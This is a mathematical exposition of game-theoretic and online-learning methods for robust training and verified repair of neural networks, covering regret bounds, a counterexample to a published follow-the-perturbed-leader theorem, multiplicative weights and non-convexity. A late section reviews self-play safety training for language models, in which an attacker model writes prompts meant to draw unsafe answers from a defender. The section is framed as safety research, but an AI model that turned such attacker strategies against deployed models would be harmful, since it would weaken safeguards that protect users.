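Every model in the run has the largest violation possible. Their average is −10/400 = −0.025, because the replies cancel after round 10, and its largest violation is 0.025. Each update adds ηθₜ to x, so the average reply equals the total movement of x divided by ηT. Since x never leaves the interval, the average is within 2/(ηT) = 1/√T of zero from any starting point.

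The best-iterate argument does not carry over here, because each violation is recorded at the input the trainer has just responded to. A low value is therefore no evidence about the rest of the region. Checking all 400 models with a verifier would not find a good one. An oracle could return θ = 0 every time, since that also meets each constraint, but its definition does not require this. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the engineer can deploy the average, which is unproblematic for a linear model but doubtful for a neural network.

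### One inequality for both arrangements

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan's framework treats the two arrangements as special cases. Let V be the average recorded violation, r_x the opponent's regret per round and r_θ the learner's. Their result amounts to the chain

V − r_θ ≤ v ≤ maxₓ g(θ̄, x) ≤ V + r_x,

where v is the pure value. On the left, V − r_θ is the average violation of the best single model on the recorded inputs, and no model's average over some inputs can exceed its worst case over all of them. The middle inequality holds because θ̄ is itself an allowed model. The last one combines convexity in θ with the definition of the opponent's regret. With several requirements, V and r_x are the largest values over the requirements, and r_θ is the learner's regret when its loss in each round is the largest of the m violations.

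Suppose both sides play until r_x + r_θ ≤ ε. If V ≤ ε − r_x, the average is ε-feasible. Otherwise V > ε − r_x ≥ r_θ, so v is positive and no robustly feasible model exists. The remaining choice is how to make the regrets small.

| Arrangement | Opponent's side | Learner's side | Main work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner updates, worst-case oracle replies | Regret at most zero | Regret bound of an online algorithm | A worst-case search for each requirement |
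| Opponent updates, training oracle replies | Regret bound of an online algorithm | V ≤ ε by the oracle's promise | A full training run |
| Both update | Regret bound of an online algorithm | Regret bound of an online algorithm | Gradients for the model and the inputs |

The last row is the new method. Each side takes one gradient step per round, based only on earlier rounds, so neither ever solves a complete optimisation problem. The number of rounds is still of order 1/ε², but each round takes less computation. If Ben-Tal and colleagues' training oracle is itself a gradient-based solver, each call may need on the order of 1/ε² steps, or about 1/ε⁴ in total. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan estimate that their method could reduce the total by a factor of order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)), where the logarithm comes from a binary search that their method needs and the solver does not. At ε = 0.01 that factor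 is roughly 2,000, ignoring constants.

The gradient method has two drawbacks. It has to continue until both regrets are small, whereas a training oracle can report infeasibility in the first round. Extra curvature in g may also speed up one side, but the overall method gets faster only if the other side speeds up too, because the slower regret determines when it can stop.

The framework also requires that at most one side respond to the other's current move. If the learner waited to see the opponent's current input while the opponent waited to see the learner's current model, neither could move. This requirement is too weak when the side that moves first uses random numbers.

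### Follow the perturbed leader

Gradient ascent on the inputs needs a convex region and a violation that is concave in x. Ben-Tal and colleagues' second algorithm was meant for regions of any shape. It assumes that g is linear in the input, so g(θ, x) = a(θ)·x + h(θ), and that a procedure M, given any linear function, can find a point of X that nearly maximises it. M is a worst-case oracle: for a fixed model, it returns an input with nearly the largest violation.

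One can often satisfy the linearity condition by changing variables. A quadratic function of a vector u is linear in the pair (uuᵀ, u), where uuᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of u. The algorithm works even though the set of such pairs is not convex. Ben-Tal and colleagues use this change of variables to apply the algorithm to robust quadratic programs, where M has to maximise a convex quadratic over a ball. This problem is non-convex, but it has fast specialised solvers.

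The opponent's online algorithm is follow the perturbed leader, from a 2005 paper by Kalai and Vempala. Plain follow-the-leader would choose the input with the largest total violation over all past models, and could then jump from one extreme to the other as the learner did in the alternating example. The perturbed version adds a random vector before maximising:

xₜ₊₁ = M(a(θ₁) + … + a(θₜ) + pₜ), with pₜ drawn uniformly from the cube [0, 1/η]ⁿ.

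The random vector makes the opponent's choice depend little on the latest model. The perturbed sum is uniform on a cube, and adding a(θₜ) shifts that cube slightly. The original and shifted cubes overlap except for a fraction of at most ηA of their volume, where A bounds the sum of the absolute entries of a(θₜ). Any perturbed sum in the overlap leads to the same choice in both cases. Responding one round late therefore adds at most ηRA to the expected regret per round, where R bounds the size of |a(θ)·x|. The perturbation adds at most D₁/η over the whole run, where D₁ is the diameter of X measured by summing absolute differences between coordinates. Choosing η to balance the two terms gives an expected regret of at most 2√(D₁RAT).

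Apart from this change, the second algorithm is the same as the first. The opponent draws its perturbed input, the training oracle replies to it, and after T rounds the algorithm returns the average model. Ben-Tal and colleagues' theorem about this algorithm is false. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average is 4ε-feasible or the algorithm correctly reports infeasibility, and that T only has to grow like log(m/δ)/ε². If it were true, it would be the more attractive of the two theorems for safety repair, because it allows irregular input regions and makes use of a worst-case verifier.

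### The counterexample

Pokutta and Xu found the error, and a one-dimensional version of their argument shows it. Require xθ + 1 ≤ 0 for every x between −1 and 1, with θ in the same range. This is impossible, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 for every θ. Follow the perturbed leader maximises a linear function over an interval, so it always plays x = 1 or x = −1 (ties have probability zero). The training oracle receives this x and returns θ = −x. Then xθ + 1 = 0, so the constraint holds and the oracle reports no problem. The same happens in every round. The algorithm then returns an average that is nearly feasible according to the theorem, but whose largest violation is at least 1.

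In this example the average at least drifts towards θ = 0, the best available model. In Pokutta and Xu's own example, the average does not drift towards the best model. Models and inputs are both points in the plane. The models fill the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), and the inputs fill the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1). The requirement is x·θ ≥ 1 for every input, so g = 1 − x·θ. No model can meet it, because a model's scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are negatives of each other, so at least one of them is zero or less. The table gives x·θ at the corners.

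| Model | Input (1, 1) | Input (−1, −1) | Input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | 3 | −5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perturbed leader again plays only corners. If it plays (1, 1) or (2, 1), the oracle's best reply is (0, 1), which scores exactly 1. If it plays (−1, −1), the best reply is (−2, −1), which scores 3. Every reply satisfies the constraint the oracle was given, so the algorithm never reports infeasibility.

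Let λ be the fraction of rounds in which the opponent plays (−1, −1). The average model is then (1 − λ)(0, 1) + λ(−2, −1) = (−2λ, 1 − 2λ), and its scores at the three corners are

- 1 − 4λ at (1, 1),
- 4λ − 1 at (−1, −1),
- 1 − 6λ at (2, 1).

The score at (−1, −1) rises with λ and the score at (2, 1) falls. Both equal −1/5 at λ = 1/5, so at any other λ one of them is lower. The output's worst score is therefore at most −1/5 however long the algorithm runs, but according to the theorem it should be close to 1. The model (0, 0) has a worst score of 0, so the algorithm also never finds the best model.

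The first algorithm handles this example correctly. Suppose it starts at the input (1, 1). The oracle replies with (0, 1), and the gradient step lowers the input's second coordinate by η, about ε/5 here. The best score that any model can reach now equals that second coordinate, so it drops with each step. After at most six steps, the best score is below 1 − ε and the oracle has to report infeasibility. The algorithm succeeds because gradient steps lead to inputs between the corners, where no single reply works.

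### Who sees the random draw

The regret bound for follow the perturbed leader averages over the random draw while holding the other player's move fixed. Ben-Tal and colleagues noticed that the models depend on the adversary's random draws, and they used a standard lemma that covers dependence on earlier draws. But the training oracle chooses θₜ after receiving xₜ, so θₜ also depends on the current draw. Averaging over xₜ with θₜ fixed therefore describes a different game from the one the algorithm plays.

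Pokutta and Xu call an adversary non-anticipating if it may use everything from earlier rounds, including the outcomes of earlier draws, and anticipating if it may also use the current round's draw. Either side of the game can be the adversary in this sense, and in the counterexample it is the training oracle. In their terms, an online algorithm is a strong learner if its regret bound holds against anticipating adversaries, and a weak learner if the bound holds only against non-anticipating ones. The "adaptive adversary" of the online learning literature is non-anticipating, so a textbook guarantee against adaptive adversaries does not make an algorithm a strong learner.

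In these terms, online gradient descent is a strong learner and follow the perturbed leader is a weak one. Exponential weighting keeps a weight on each of several experts and lowers the weights of those that do badly. It is deterministic and strong if it outputs the weighted average of the experts' predictions, and weak if it picks one expert at random according to the weights.

This gives a few sound pairings, all of which require g to be convex in θ. Here R_θ and R_x are the total regrets of the learner and the opponent.

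| Learner | Opponent | Who sees the current move? | Average model's worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Neither | At most v + (R_θ + R_x)/T |
| Exact training oracle | Strong | The learner | At most v + R_x/T |
| Strong | Worst-case oracle | The opponent | At most v + R_θ/T |
| Training oracle | Weak | The learner | No guarantee |
| Weak | Worst-case oracle | The opponent | No guarantee |

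The fourth row is Ben-Tal and colleagues' second algorithm. The first row shows one way to fix it, which keeps follow the perturbed leader for the opponent but replaces the training oracle with a learner that uses only earlier inputs. When g is linear in both arguments, both sides can use follow the perturbed leader, and each needs only a procedure that optimises linear functions over its own set. The second row allows an approximate training oracle. If losses are never negative and the oracle always gets within a factor C of the best possible loss, the final bound is Cv + R_x/T.

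The sound pairings require g to be concave in x only where the opponent's regret bound depends on it. Pokutta and Xu also prove a version of the first row that does not require g to be convex in θ. This version returns a mixture that draws one of the T models at random, and the mixture's worst expected violation is within (R_θ + R_x)/T of the mixed value. The expectation is meaningful only if whoever picks the input at deployment cannot see which model was drawn.

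The same issue arises in repair. Suppose an algorithm maintains a distribution over candidate networks, samples one each round, and sends it to a verifier. The verifier chooses its counterexample after seeing the sampled network, so a regret bound that relied on the randomness no longer applies. Changing the algorithm does not help when the mixed value w is below the pure value v. A worst-case oracle finds a violation of at least v in every round, whichever network it receives. Some mixture has an expected violation of at most w at every input, so at least one network in that mixture averages at most w over the recorded inputs. The regret is therefore at least (v − w)T. For models A and B in the three-input game, where v = 1 and w = −0.2, that is at least 1.2 per round for any algorithm that submits one of the two models. In a convex problem, averaging the models in a mixture gives a single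 model that does at least as well, so v and w are equal and this lower bound is zero.

An engineer who wants a randomised method has to give the verifier the whole distribution and ask for the input with the largest expected violation. When the adversary is the learner, the corresponding fix is to give the training oracle the adversary's distribution over inputs. In the one-dimensional counterexample, an oracle given x = 1 and x = −1 with equal weight would find an average violation of 1 for every θ and report infeasibility at once. Pokutta and Xu note that Chen and colleagues' method for non-convex losses avoids the problem this way.

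Randomness does no harm if the algorithm draws it after the verifier answers. This is usually true of random training batches, because earlier batches have already fixed the network that the verifier sees, and the next batch affects only the next update. If the noisy gradient is right on average, online gradient descent's regret bound against any fixed model still holds in expectation.

### What became of the second algorithm

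Ben-Tal and colleagues published their paper in *Operations Research* in 2015, and Pokutta and Xu circulated the first version of theirs in February 2017. There appears to be no published reply or erratum, and neither Princeton's catalogue entry for the 2015 article nor its EconPapers record shows a correction. In the November 2017 revision of their paper, Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan still offer follow the perturbed leader as an option for the opponent, and add that Ben-Tal and colleagues' approach has the same flexibility. The option is valid when the learner moves without seeing the draw, but the claim about Ben-Tal and colleagues' approach repeats the mistake that Pokutta and Xu identified.

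The main application is unaffected, because the same paper by Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan handles robust quadratic programs without random draws. It rewrites the opponent's problem as a convex one, so deterministic gradient steps work. This method needs a similar number of rounds, and the opponent's most computationally demanding operation is finding the top eigenvector of a matrix.

Online Frank–Wolfe is a possible substitute in other problems where the opponent has only the procedure M. It uses no randomness, and in each round it calls M once and moves the current input slightly towards the point M returns. The current input is then an average of points in X, so it may lie outside X if X is not convex. In that case, the training oracle has to accept a weighted set of inputs instead of a single input.

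The drawback is speed. According to *Sharp Oracle-Regret Tradeoffs for Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization* (2026), a constant number of calls to M per round gives regret of order T^(3/4), so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, each with its own training run. With about T calls to M per round, the regret falls to order √T and the number of rounds to order 1/ε². Both options make on the order of 1/ε⁴ calls to M in total, so the second is better whenever training runs take up most of the computation.

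## What changes when the model is a neural network

The proofs for a learner that updates online used convexity in θ twice. Gradient descent's regret bound requires a function that lies above its tangents, and the averaging argument requires the averaged model to violate the requirement no more than the models do on average. Neural networks generally have neither property, and both can fail even with a single neuron.

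Suppose the neuron has one weight θ between −1 and 1 and outputs max(0, θx). The output must be at least 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, so g(θ, x) = 1 − max(0, θx).

| | x = 1 | x = −1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| θ = −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| θ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two networks each fail at a different input, and their average, θ = 0, fails at both. For every θ, the neuron outputs zero on at least one of the inputs, so the pure value is 1. Drawing θ = 1 or θ = −1 with equal probability gives an expected violation of 1/2 at each input. No mixture does better, because g(θ, 1) + g(θ, −1) = 2 − |θ|, which is at least 1. The mixed value is therefore 1/2.

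Suppose online gradient descent starts at θ = 0.5 against a worst-case oracle. The oracle returns x = −1, where the neuron is inactive and the gradient is zero, so the learner does not move. This repeats in every later round, and the learner loses 1 each time, while θ = −1 would have lost nothing. The tangent to the loss at θ = 0.5 is a flat line at height 1, and the loss drops below it on the way to θ = −1.

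The game also has a value in mixed strategies when the network is larger. *DUEL* (2026), which trains multimodal models by self-play, relies on Glicksberg's theorem that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if the payoff is continuous and both sides choose from closed, bounded sets. Networks with bounded weights and inputs meet these conditions, but the theorem gives no method for finding the equilibrium.

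### Why the learner has to randomise

The earlier lower bound of v − w on regret per round applies to every deterministic learner, because the verifier receives the network before it returns a counterexample. For the neuron, this bound is 1/2. The learner's loss is 1 in every round, while the violations of θ = 1 and θ = −1 add up to 1 at either input, so one of these two values has an average loss of at most 1/2.

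*Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) proves a similar result for a continuum of choices. The learner picks a point between −D and D, and the opponent responds with a tent-shaped loss that has height D/2 at that point and falls to zero at a distance of D/2. The learner therefore loses D/2 every round. In any round, at most one of the points −D and D has a positive loss, and that loss is at most D/2, so one of the two points has an average loss of at most D/4. Any deterministic algorithm therefore has regret of at least D/4 per round.

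A no-regret learner for neural networks therefore has to randomise and give the verifier its whole distribution. For a mixture of N networks, this is possible in principle by placing the networks side by side, averaging their violations in a final layer, and giving the verifier the resulting network, which is N times as large.

### Multiplicative weights

Letting the opponent do the learning is usually easier. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) does this for a finite list of losses L₁, …, L_m, each between 0 and 1. In a repair, Lᵢ(θ) could be the violation at the i-th input on a list, with negative values set to zero and the result rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

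Their training oracle takes weights p(1), …, p(m) that add up to 1. It is α-approximate if the model it returns has a weighted loss of at most α times the smallest possible. The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats two steps T times:

1. Call the oracle on the current weights pₜ to get a model θₜ.
2. Multiply each weight by exp(ηLᵢ(θₜ)), so that losses on which θₜ did badly gain weight, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

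The algorithm returns the mixture that draws one of the T models uniformly at random. In the neuron example, the weights start equal and the oracle returns, say, θ = 1. The weight on x = −1 then rises, so the oracle returns θ = −1, after which the weights are equal again. The models keep alternating, and the mixture is optimal after any even number of rounds.

To bound the opponent's regret, let Sᵢ be the total of Lᵢ over the rounds so far and let W be the sum of exp(ηSᵢ) over all m losses. W starts at m. Write ℓₜ for the weighted loss of θₜ under pₜ. In round t, W grows by the factor Σ pₜ(i) exp(ηLᵢ(θₜ)), which by a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) is at most exp(ηℓₜ + η²/8). After T rounds, W is at least exp(η maxᵢ Sᵢ), so taking logarithms gives

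maxᵢ Sᵢ ≤ Σ ℓₜ + (ln m)/η + ηT/8.

With η = √(8 ln m / T), the last two terms come to √(T ln m / 2), so the opponent's regret per round is at most √(ln m / (2T)). Chen and colleagues state a bound twice as large, √(2 ln m / T). (They pair it with a step size a quarter of this one, for which the derivation above gives a constant about 6% larger than theirs.)

The guarantee for the mixture follows in three steps.

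| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| maxᵢ (1/T) Σ Lᵢ(θₜ) ≤ (1/T) Σ ℓₜ + √(2 ln m / T) | The opponent's regret bound |
| ≤ α (1/T) Σ minθ Σᵢ pₜ(i)Lᵢ(θ) + √(2 ln m / T) | The oracle's promise in each round |
| ≤ αv + √(2 ln m / T) | A model with worst-case loss v has a weighted loss of at most v |

No step uses convexity in θ or the number of parameters. Chen and colleagues show in an appendix that the last row also holds with the mixed value w in place of v. The best mixture has a weighted loss of at most w under any weights, so at least one model in it does too. The algorithm therefore competes with the best mixture, which may be much better than any single network.

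For infinitely many losses, Chen and colleagues replace the weights with gradient ascent on a parameter z from a convex set Z. The loss has to be concave in z and change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The bound becomes αv + B√(2/T), where B is the length of the longest z in Z. The concavity requirement is a problem for repair because the violation of a ReLU network is generally not concave in its input. Putting a grid over the region avoids this requirement, but a grid with 1,000 values for each of an aircraft network's five inputs has 10¹⁵ points. That hardly affects the regret bound, because ln m is only about 35, but the algorithm cannot store that many weights.

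### Finding one good model can be NP-hard

One might hope to use the same oracle to find a single robust model. Chen and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect oracle. Their proof starts from set packing, the problem of choosing k non-overlapping subsets from a given collection of subsets of m elements. They turn it into a robust optimisation problem with one loss function per element, in which a solution is a set of k items. There are two kinds of item:

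- for each function, k private items, each of which costs 1/k under that function and nothing under the others;
- for each subset, one item that costs 2/m under the functions whose elements it contains and 1/(km) under the rest.

The training problem is easy here because, for any weights, the k private items of the function with the smallest weight form an optimal solution. A good mixture is also easy to find. Picking a function uniformly at random and using its private items gives an expected loss of 1/m under every function.

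Finding a single near-optimal solution, however, is at least as hard as set packing. If k non-overlapping subsets exist, their items cost less than 3/m under every function. Otherwise, every solution costs at least 4/m under some function, because it contains either two overlapping subsets or a private item. A private item costs 1/k, which is more than 4/m when k < m/4, and set packing stays hard under that restriction. An algorithm that always finds a solution within 1/m of the best can therefore determine whether k non-overlapping subsets exist. The theorem as stated allows an error of k/m, but the proof only supports 1/m. The result concerns sets of items, not neural networks, so it does not show that any particular repair is hard. It does mean that perfect training under every weighting is not a general method for finding a single robust model.

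### The 2017 digit experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST handwritten digits, using small networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They used four sets of image corruptions (changed backgrounds, shrinking, pixel noise and a mixture of these), with four versions of each image per set. Each loss was the average cross-entropy under one corruption. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right digit. They ran 50 rounds of 500 training steps each.

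Two methods implement the oracle. The hybrid method corrupts each training image at random according to the weights, and the composite method trains on all four versions of each image at once and weights their losses. The table gives the worst-case loss over the four corruptions, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Backgrounds | Shrinking | Pixel noise | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
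| Alternate between corruptions | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Equal weights throughout | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Multiplicative weights, hybrid | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Multiplicative weights, composite | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite, with outputs averaged | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The first five rows report the expected loss of a mixture of networks, although Chen and colleagues call it "individual" loss. The last row gives the loss after averaging the outputs of all 50 networks, which cannot be higher than the mixture's because cross-entropy is convex in the output. The improvement is large, but it is hard to know how much comes from multiplicative weights, because the published table has no averaged-output figure for the equal-weights baseline. Averaging would probably have helped there too. The comparison between mixtures is the clearest evidence for multiplicative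 weights, which beat equal weights by a lot on backgrounds and by very little on pixel noise.

With m = 4 and T = 50, the bound guarantees a worst-case loss within √(2 ln 4 / 50) ≈ 0.24 of α times the best possible, provided that losses stay between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and one baseline reached 28.35. Rescaling the bound to allow losses that high would raise 0.24 to 6.7, which is useless because assigning every digit a probability of 1/10 gives a loss of only 2.30. The experiment therefore suggests that the method works, but it does not test the theorem. It also does not test repair, because it measures average losses over images, while repair involves requirements at every input.

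Chen and colleagues also tried a larger step size, which worked better because the weights settled sooner. At T = 50 this step size is about 0.56, compared with 0.12 in their theorem and 0.47 in the derivation above.

### Can ordinary training serve as the oracle?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neural network training has no performance guarantee, and assume that stochastic gradient descent achieves some α. Nobody can measure this α for a large network, because it compares the training loss with an unknown minimum.

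The assumption is also far too strong for a feasible repair, where some network satisfies the requirement at every listed input. The smallest weighted loss is then zero, and so is any multiple of it, so an oracle with a finite α must return a network with zero weighted loss. Because multiplicative weights never reach zero, that network satisfies the requirement at every listed input, and the algorithm would be finished after its first call. An additive error makes more sense here, and Chen and colleagues note that their results carry over to it. If each weighted loss is within β of the smallest possible, the mixture's worst expected loss is at most w + β + √(2 ln m / T).

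An engineer can still judge the mixture without knowing α or β. Updating the weights already requires computing every Lᵢ(θₜ). When each Lᵢ is summed over the T rounds, the largest total divided by T is the mixture's exact worst-case expected loss on the list. Knowing α or β would add a guarantee before training starts and a comparison with the best possible result. If neither is known, a high loss could mean that the requirement is impossible or that training went badly, and the algorithm provides no way to determine which.

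### Randomised learners with a training oracle

The learner can also be the side with the regret bound, as long as it randomises. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, use follow the perturbed leader for this. In each round the learner plays

θₜ = a minimiser of g(θ, x₁) + … + g(θ, xₜ₋₁) − σₜ·θ,

where each coordinate of σₜ comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η. The earlier proof for follow the perturbed leader no longer works, because it needed the losses and the perturbation both to be linear. Agarwal and colleagues show instead that the noise stabilises the minimiser.

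Suppose the model has a single parameter, which lies in an interval of length D, and each loss has a slope of at most G. Increasing σ can only move the minimiser up. Increasing it by 2G outweighs any single loss, so the lower of θₜ and θₜ₊₁ at noise σ + 2G is at least as high as the higher of the two at noise σ. If η is small, an exponential distribution barely changes when it shifts by 2G, so the expected distance between θₜ and θₜ₊₁ is at most 2ηGD. Responding one round late therefore adds at most 2ηG²D to the expected regret per round, and the perturbation adds at most D/η in total. Setting η = 1/(G√(2T)) gives an expected regret of at most 2√2·GD√T.

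In the neuron example, this learner plays θ = 1 unless the count of x = −1 exceeds the count of x = 1 by more than 2σ. An opponent who cannot see σ does not know which input to send. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar neuron to explain why ordinary regularisation cannot replace noise. A penalty on the size of θ pulls it towards zero, but θ = 0 fails at both inputs, so the penalty does not lead the learner to a stable compromise.

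For d parameters, their regret bound grows as T^(2/3), which Suggala and Netrapalli improve to √T. Suggala and Netrapalli also allow for an imperfect oracle, one whose result is within a + b‖σ‖₁ of the minimum, where ‖σ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of σ. The average regret is then of order

d^(3/2)/√T + a + b·d^(3/2)·√T.

Training has to be very accurate even though a is added only once, because a is an error in the total loss over all past inputs. To keep a at 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, the trainer has to get within 0.01 of the best total over 10,000 counterexamples, or one millionth per counterexample. In Chen and colleagues' method the weights add up to 1, so an error of 0.01 in the weighted loss adds 0.01 however many rounds there are. The dimension is also a problem, since d^(3/2) is roughly 1.5 million for an aircraft network with about 13,300 parameters.

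Suggala and Netrapalli say that stochastic gradient descent seems to find nearly optimal networks reasonably fast, but this informal remark does not bound a or b. Agarwal and colleagues likewise argue only informally that adding a linear term should not make training harder. Earlier theoretical work found that, without this term, online learning with an optimisation oracle can take exponentially more computation than learning from a fixed distribution.

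The guarantee also fails against a verifier that sees θₜ, because follow the perturbed leader is a weak learner. If both sides use it and neither sees the other's current draw, their average play approaches a mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that finding such an equilibrium is no harder than computing best responses. This helps little with repair, because in round t the verifier has to maximise the combined violation of all t − 1 earlier networks plus a linear term, which is a verification problem t − 1 times as large as the original.

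*Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (2017) instead weakens the goal, replacing the usual equilibrium with a local one that algorithms can reach efficiently in any non-convex game. But local optimality is too weak for repair, because the neuron with θ = 0.5 facing x = −1 has the largest possible violation and no small change to θ reduces it.

### Very wide networks

Gradient descent regains a regret bound when the network is so wide that its weights hardly need to move during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights near their random starting values. Gao, Cai and colleagues used this to show that adversarial training gets within ε of the best robust loss (*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, 2019). They measure the trained network's loss against whichever attack the training used, so the guarantee is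 weak if the falsifier is weak.

Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, turn the idea into a general regret bound. They call a loss ε-nearly convex if it never drops more than ε below its tangents. Each use of the tangent inequality in the gradient descent proof then costs an extra ε, so the regret per round rises by at most ε. For a network with one hidden layer of N units and a smooth activation function, with inputs of length 1 and weights within a distance R of where they started, the regret per round is at most

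3CLR/√T + 2CLR²/√N.

Here C bounds the slope and curvature of the activation function, and L bounds the slope of the loss. If C, L and R are all 1, reducing each term to 0.005 takes 360,000 rounds and 160,000 hidden units. Gradient descent is deterministic, so the bound holds against a verifier that has access to every network, and the best-iterate argument then yields a single network. Therefore, the gap between pure and mixed values must also be small within that neighbourhood.

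For deep ReLU networks, the required width grows as ε⁻⁶. Chen, Minasyan and colleagues also want the neighbourhood to contain networks that can fit any k well-separated data points. The width they show is sufficient for this includes a factor of k³⁶, which is about 69 billion for k = 2. These widths are sufficient for the proof, but they don't show that smaller networks fail. A bound in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) has an extra error that falls only as N^(−1/4), where N is the width, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times the width. The bound also averages over randomly drawn inputs, so it can't guarantee a requirement that must hold for every input.

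The loss also has to be convex in the network's output. Limiting the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500 satisfies this condition because the violation is linear in the scores. φ2 does not satisfy it, because its violation subtracts the largest of four scores and the negative of a maximum is concave.

A regret bound against networks near the starting point is useful only if one of those networks has low robust loss. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that the best robust loss in the neighbourhood used by Gao and colleagues could be large. Gao and colleagues proved that the loss becomes small for two-layer networks with a quadratic version of the ReLU, but the width and running time grow as 1/ε raised to a power proportional to the input dimension.

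### Self-play training of language models

Several recent methods treat safety training for language models as a game. An attacker model writes prompts, a defender model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. The theorems for these methods mostly describe equilibria and give little information about whether training reaches one.

The exception is *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), which proves that T iterations reach an approximate equilibrium with error of order 1/√T. The proof assumes that both players solve their optimisation problems exactly and that the objective is linear in each policy. The second assumption holds if a policy can be any distribution over answers to each prompt. A mixture of two such policies is then also a policy, so the pure and mixed values are equal. But the objective is not linear in a network's parameters, and a network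 of fixed size may be unable to represent the mixture.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model as both attacker and defender, and report that this cuts attack success rates by up to 95% in models that already had safety training. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender is safe on every prompt. Suppose some prompt got an unsafe answer, with a score of −1. The attacker could send it every time, so the equilibrium score would be −1. But the defender would score at least zero by refusing everything, so it could gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the equilibrium.

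This is a valid argument about an ideal game, and Liu and colleagues state that it does not guarantee convergence. It has two further weaknesses. First, if the defender's answers are random, the argument only shows that the expected score is non-negative, which still allows unsafe answers 30% of the time if the other answers score 1. Second, they claim that the theorem still applies when the defender must not refuse harmless requests, but the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rule excludes. The proof would have to assume instead that some defender refuses exactly the harmful prompts, which is a much stronger assumption.

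*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) handles random answers with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. An optimal defender gives only top-scoring answers, and refusal scores at least zero, so every answer it could give is safe. This treats each prompt as a separate problem, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. For the neuron, θ = 1 is optimal when x = 1 and θ = −1 is optimal when x = −1, but no θ is optimal for both. Wen and colleagues say computing their equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and they train by freezing one side while updating the other.

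*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) drops the zero-sum assumption on the grounds that attackers and defenders do not have exactly opposite goals. This may be more realistic, but low regret then no longer guarantees a bound on the worst-case violation, because an attacker with low regret on some other objective may not have found the inputs where the defender fails worst.

Training that alternates between the attacker and the defender has the same problem as the neuron, where a learner that responds only to the latest input switches between θ = 1 and θ = −1 forever. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in language models, where the attacker settles on a few successful strategies and the defender becomes vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to resist. The method rewards the attacker for variety and keeps a pool of successful attacks, from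 which the defender trains on those that seem most dangerous. Like multiplicative weights, the pool keeps old inputs in use. But by default the method shrinks the evidence about each attack by 10% per round, and it deletes attacks that no longer seem dangerous. The regret bound for multiplicative weights requires the full totals, so it does not cover this method.

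## What averaging and mixing networks preserve

A run of multiplicative weights produces T networks, none of which has to be good on its own. Chen and colleagues prove the same bound, αv + √(2 ln m / T), for three ways of combining them, but the bound's conditions and meaning differ among the three.

| Combination | Condition | What the bound limits | Networks run per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight average | Violation convex in the parameters | The violation of a single network | 1 |
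| Output average | Violation convex in the outputs | The violation of the combined function | T |
| Random draw | None | The expected violation at each input | 1 |

Neural networks rarely satisfy the condition for averaging weights. Half of the ten aircraft requirements satisfy the condition for averaging outputs. A random draw needs no condition but has the weakest guarantee.

### Averaging the weights

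Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a useless network, even if the two compute exactly the same function. The two networks below, for example, each have one input and two hidden ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second weight. The networks differ only in the order of their units.

| | Unit 1, input and output weights | Unit 2, input and output weights | Function |
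|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x |
| Second network | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −max(0, −x) + max(0, x) = x |
| Weight average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks satisfy the requirement that the output stay within 0.1 of x for every x between −1 and 1, but averaging their parameters gives a network whose output is off by 1 at both endpoints.

The order of the units in a hidden layer doesn't affect the output, so each 50-unit layer of an aircraft network has 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, equivalent arrangements. Nothing makes two training runs from different random starting points end up with the same arrangement. Reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging solves the problem in this example, but independently trained networks may not have matching units in any order.

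Averaging works much better when the networks share a starting point. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often keep their accuracy when averaged, and practitioners call these averages model soups. They work because of linear mode connectivity, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between two sets of weights. However, low average loss on test data is weak evidence of safety, because a violation on rare inputs hardly changes the average.

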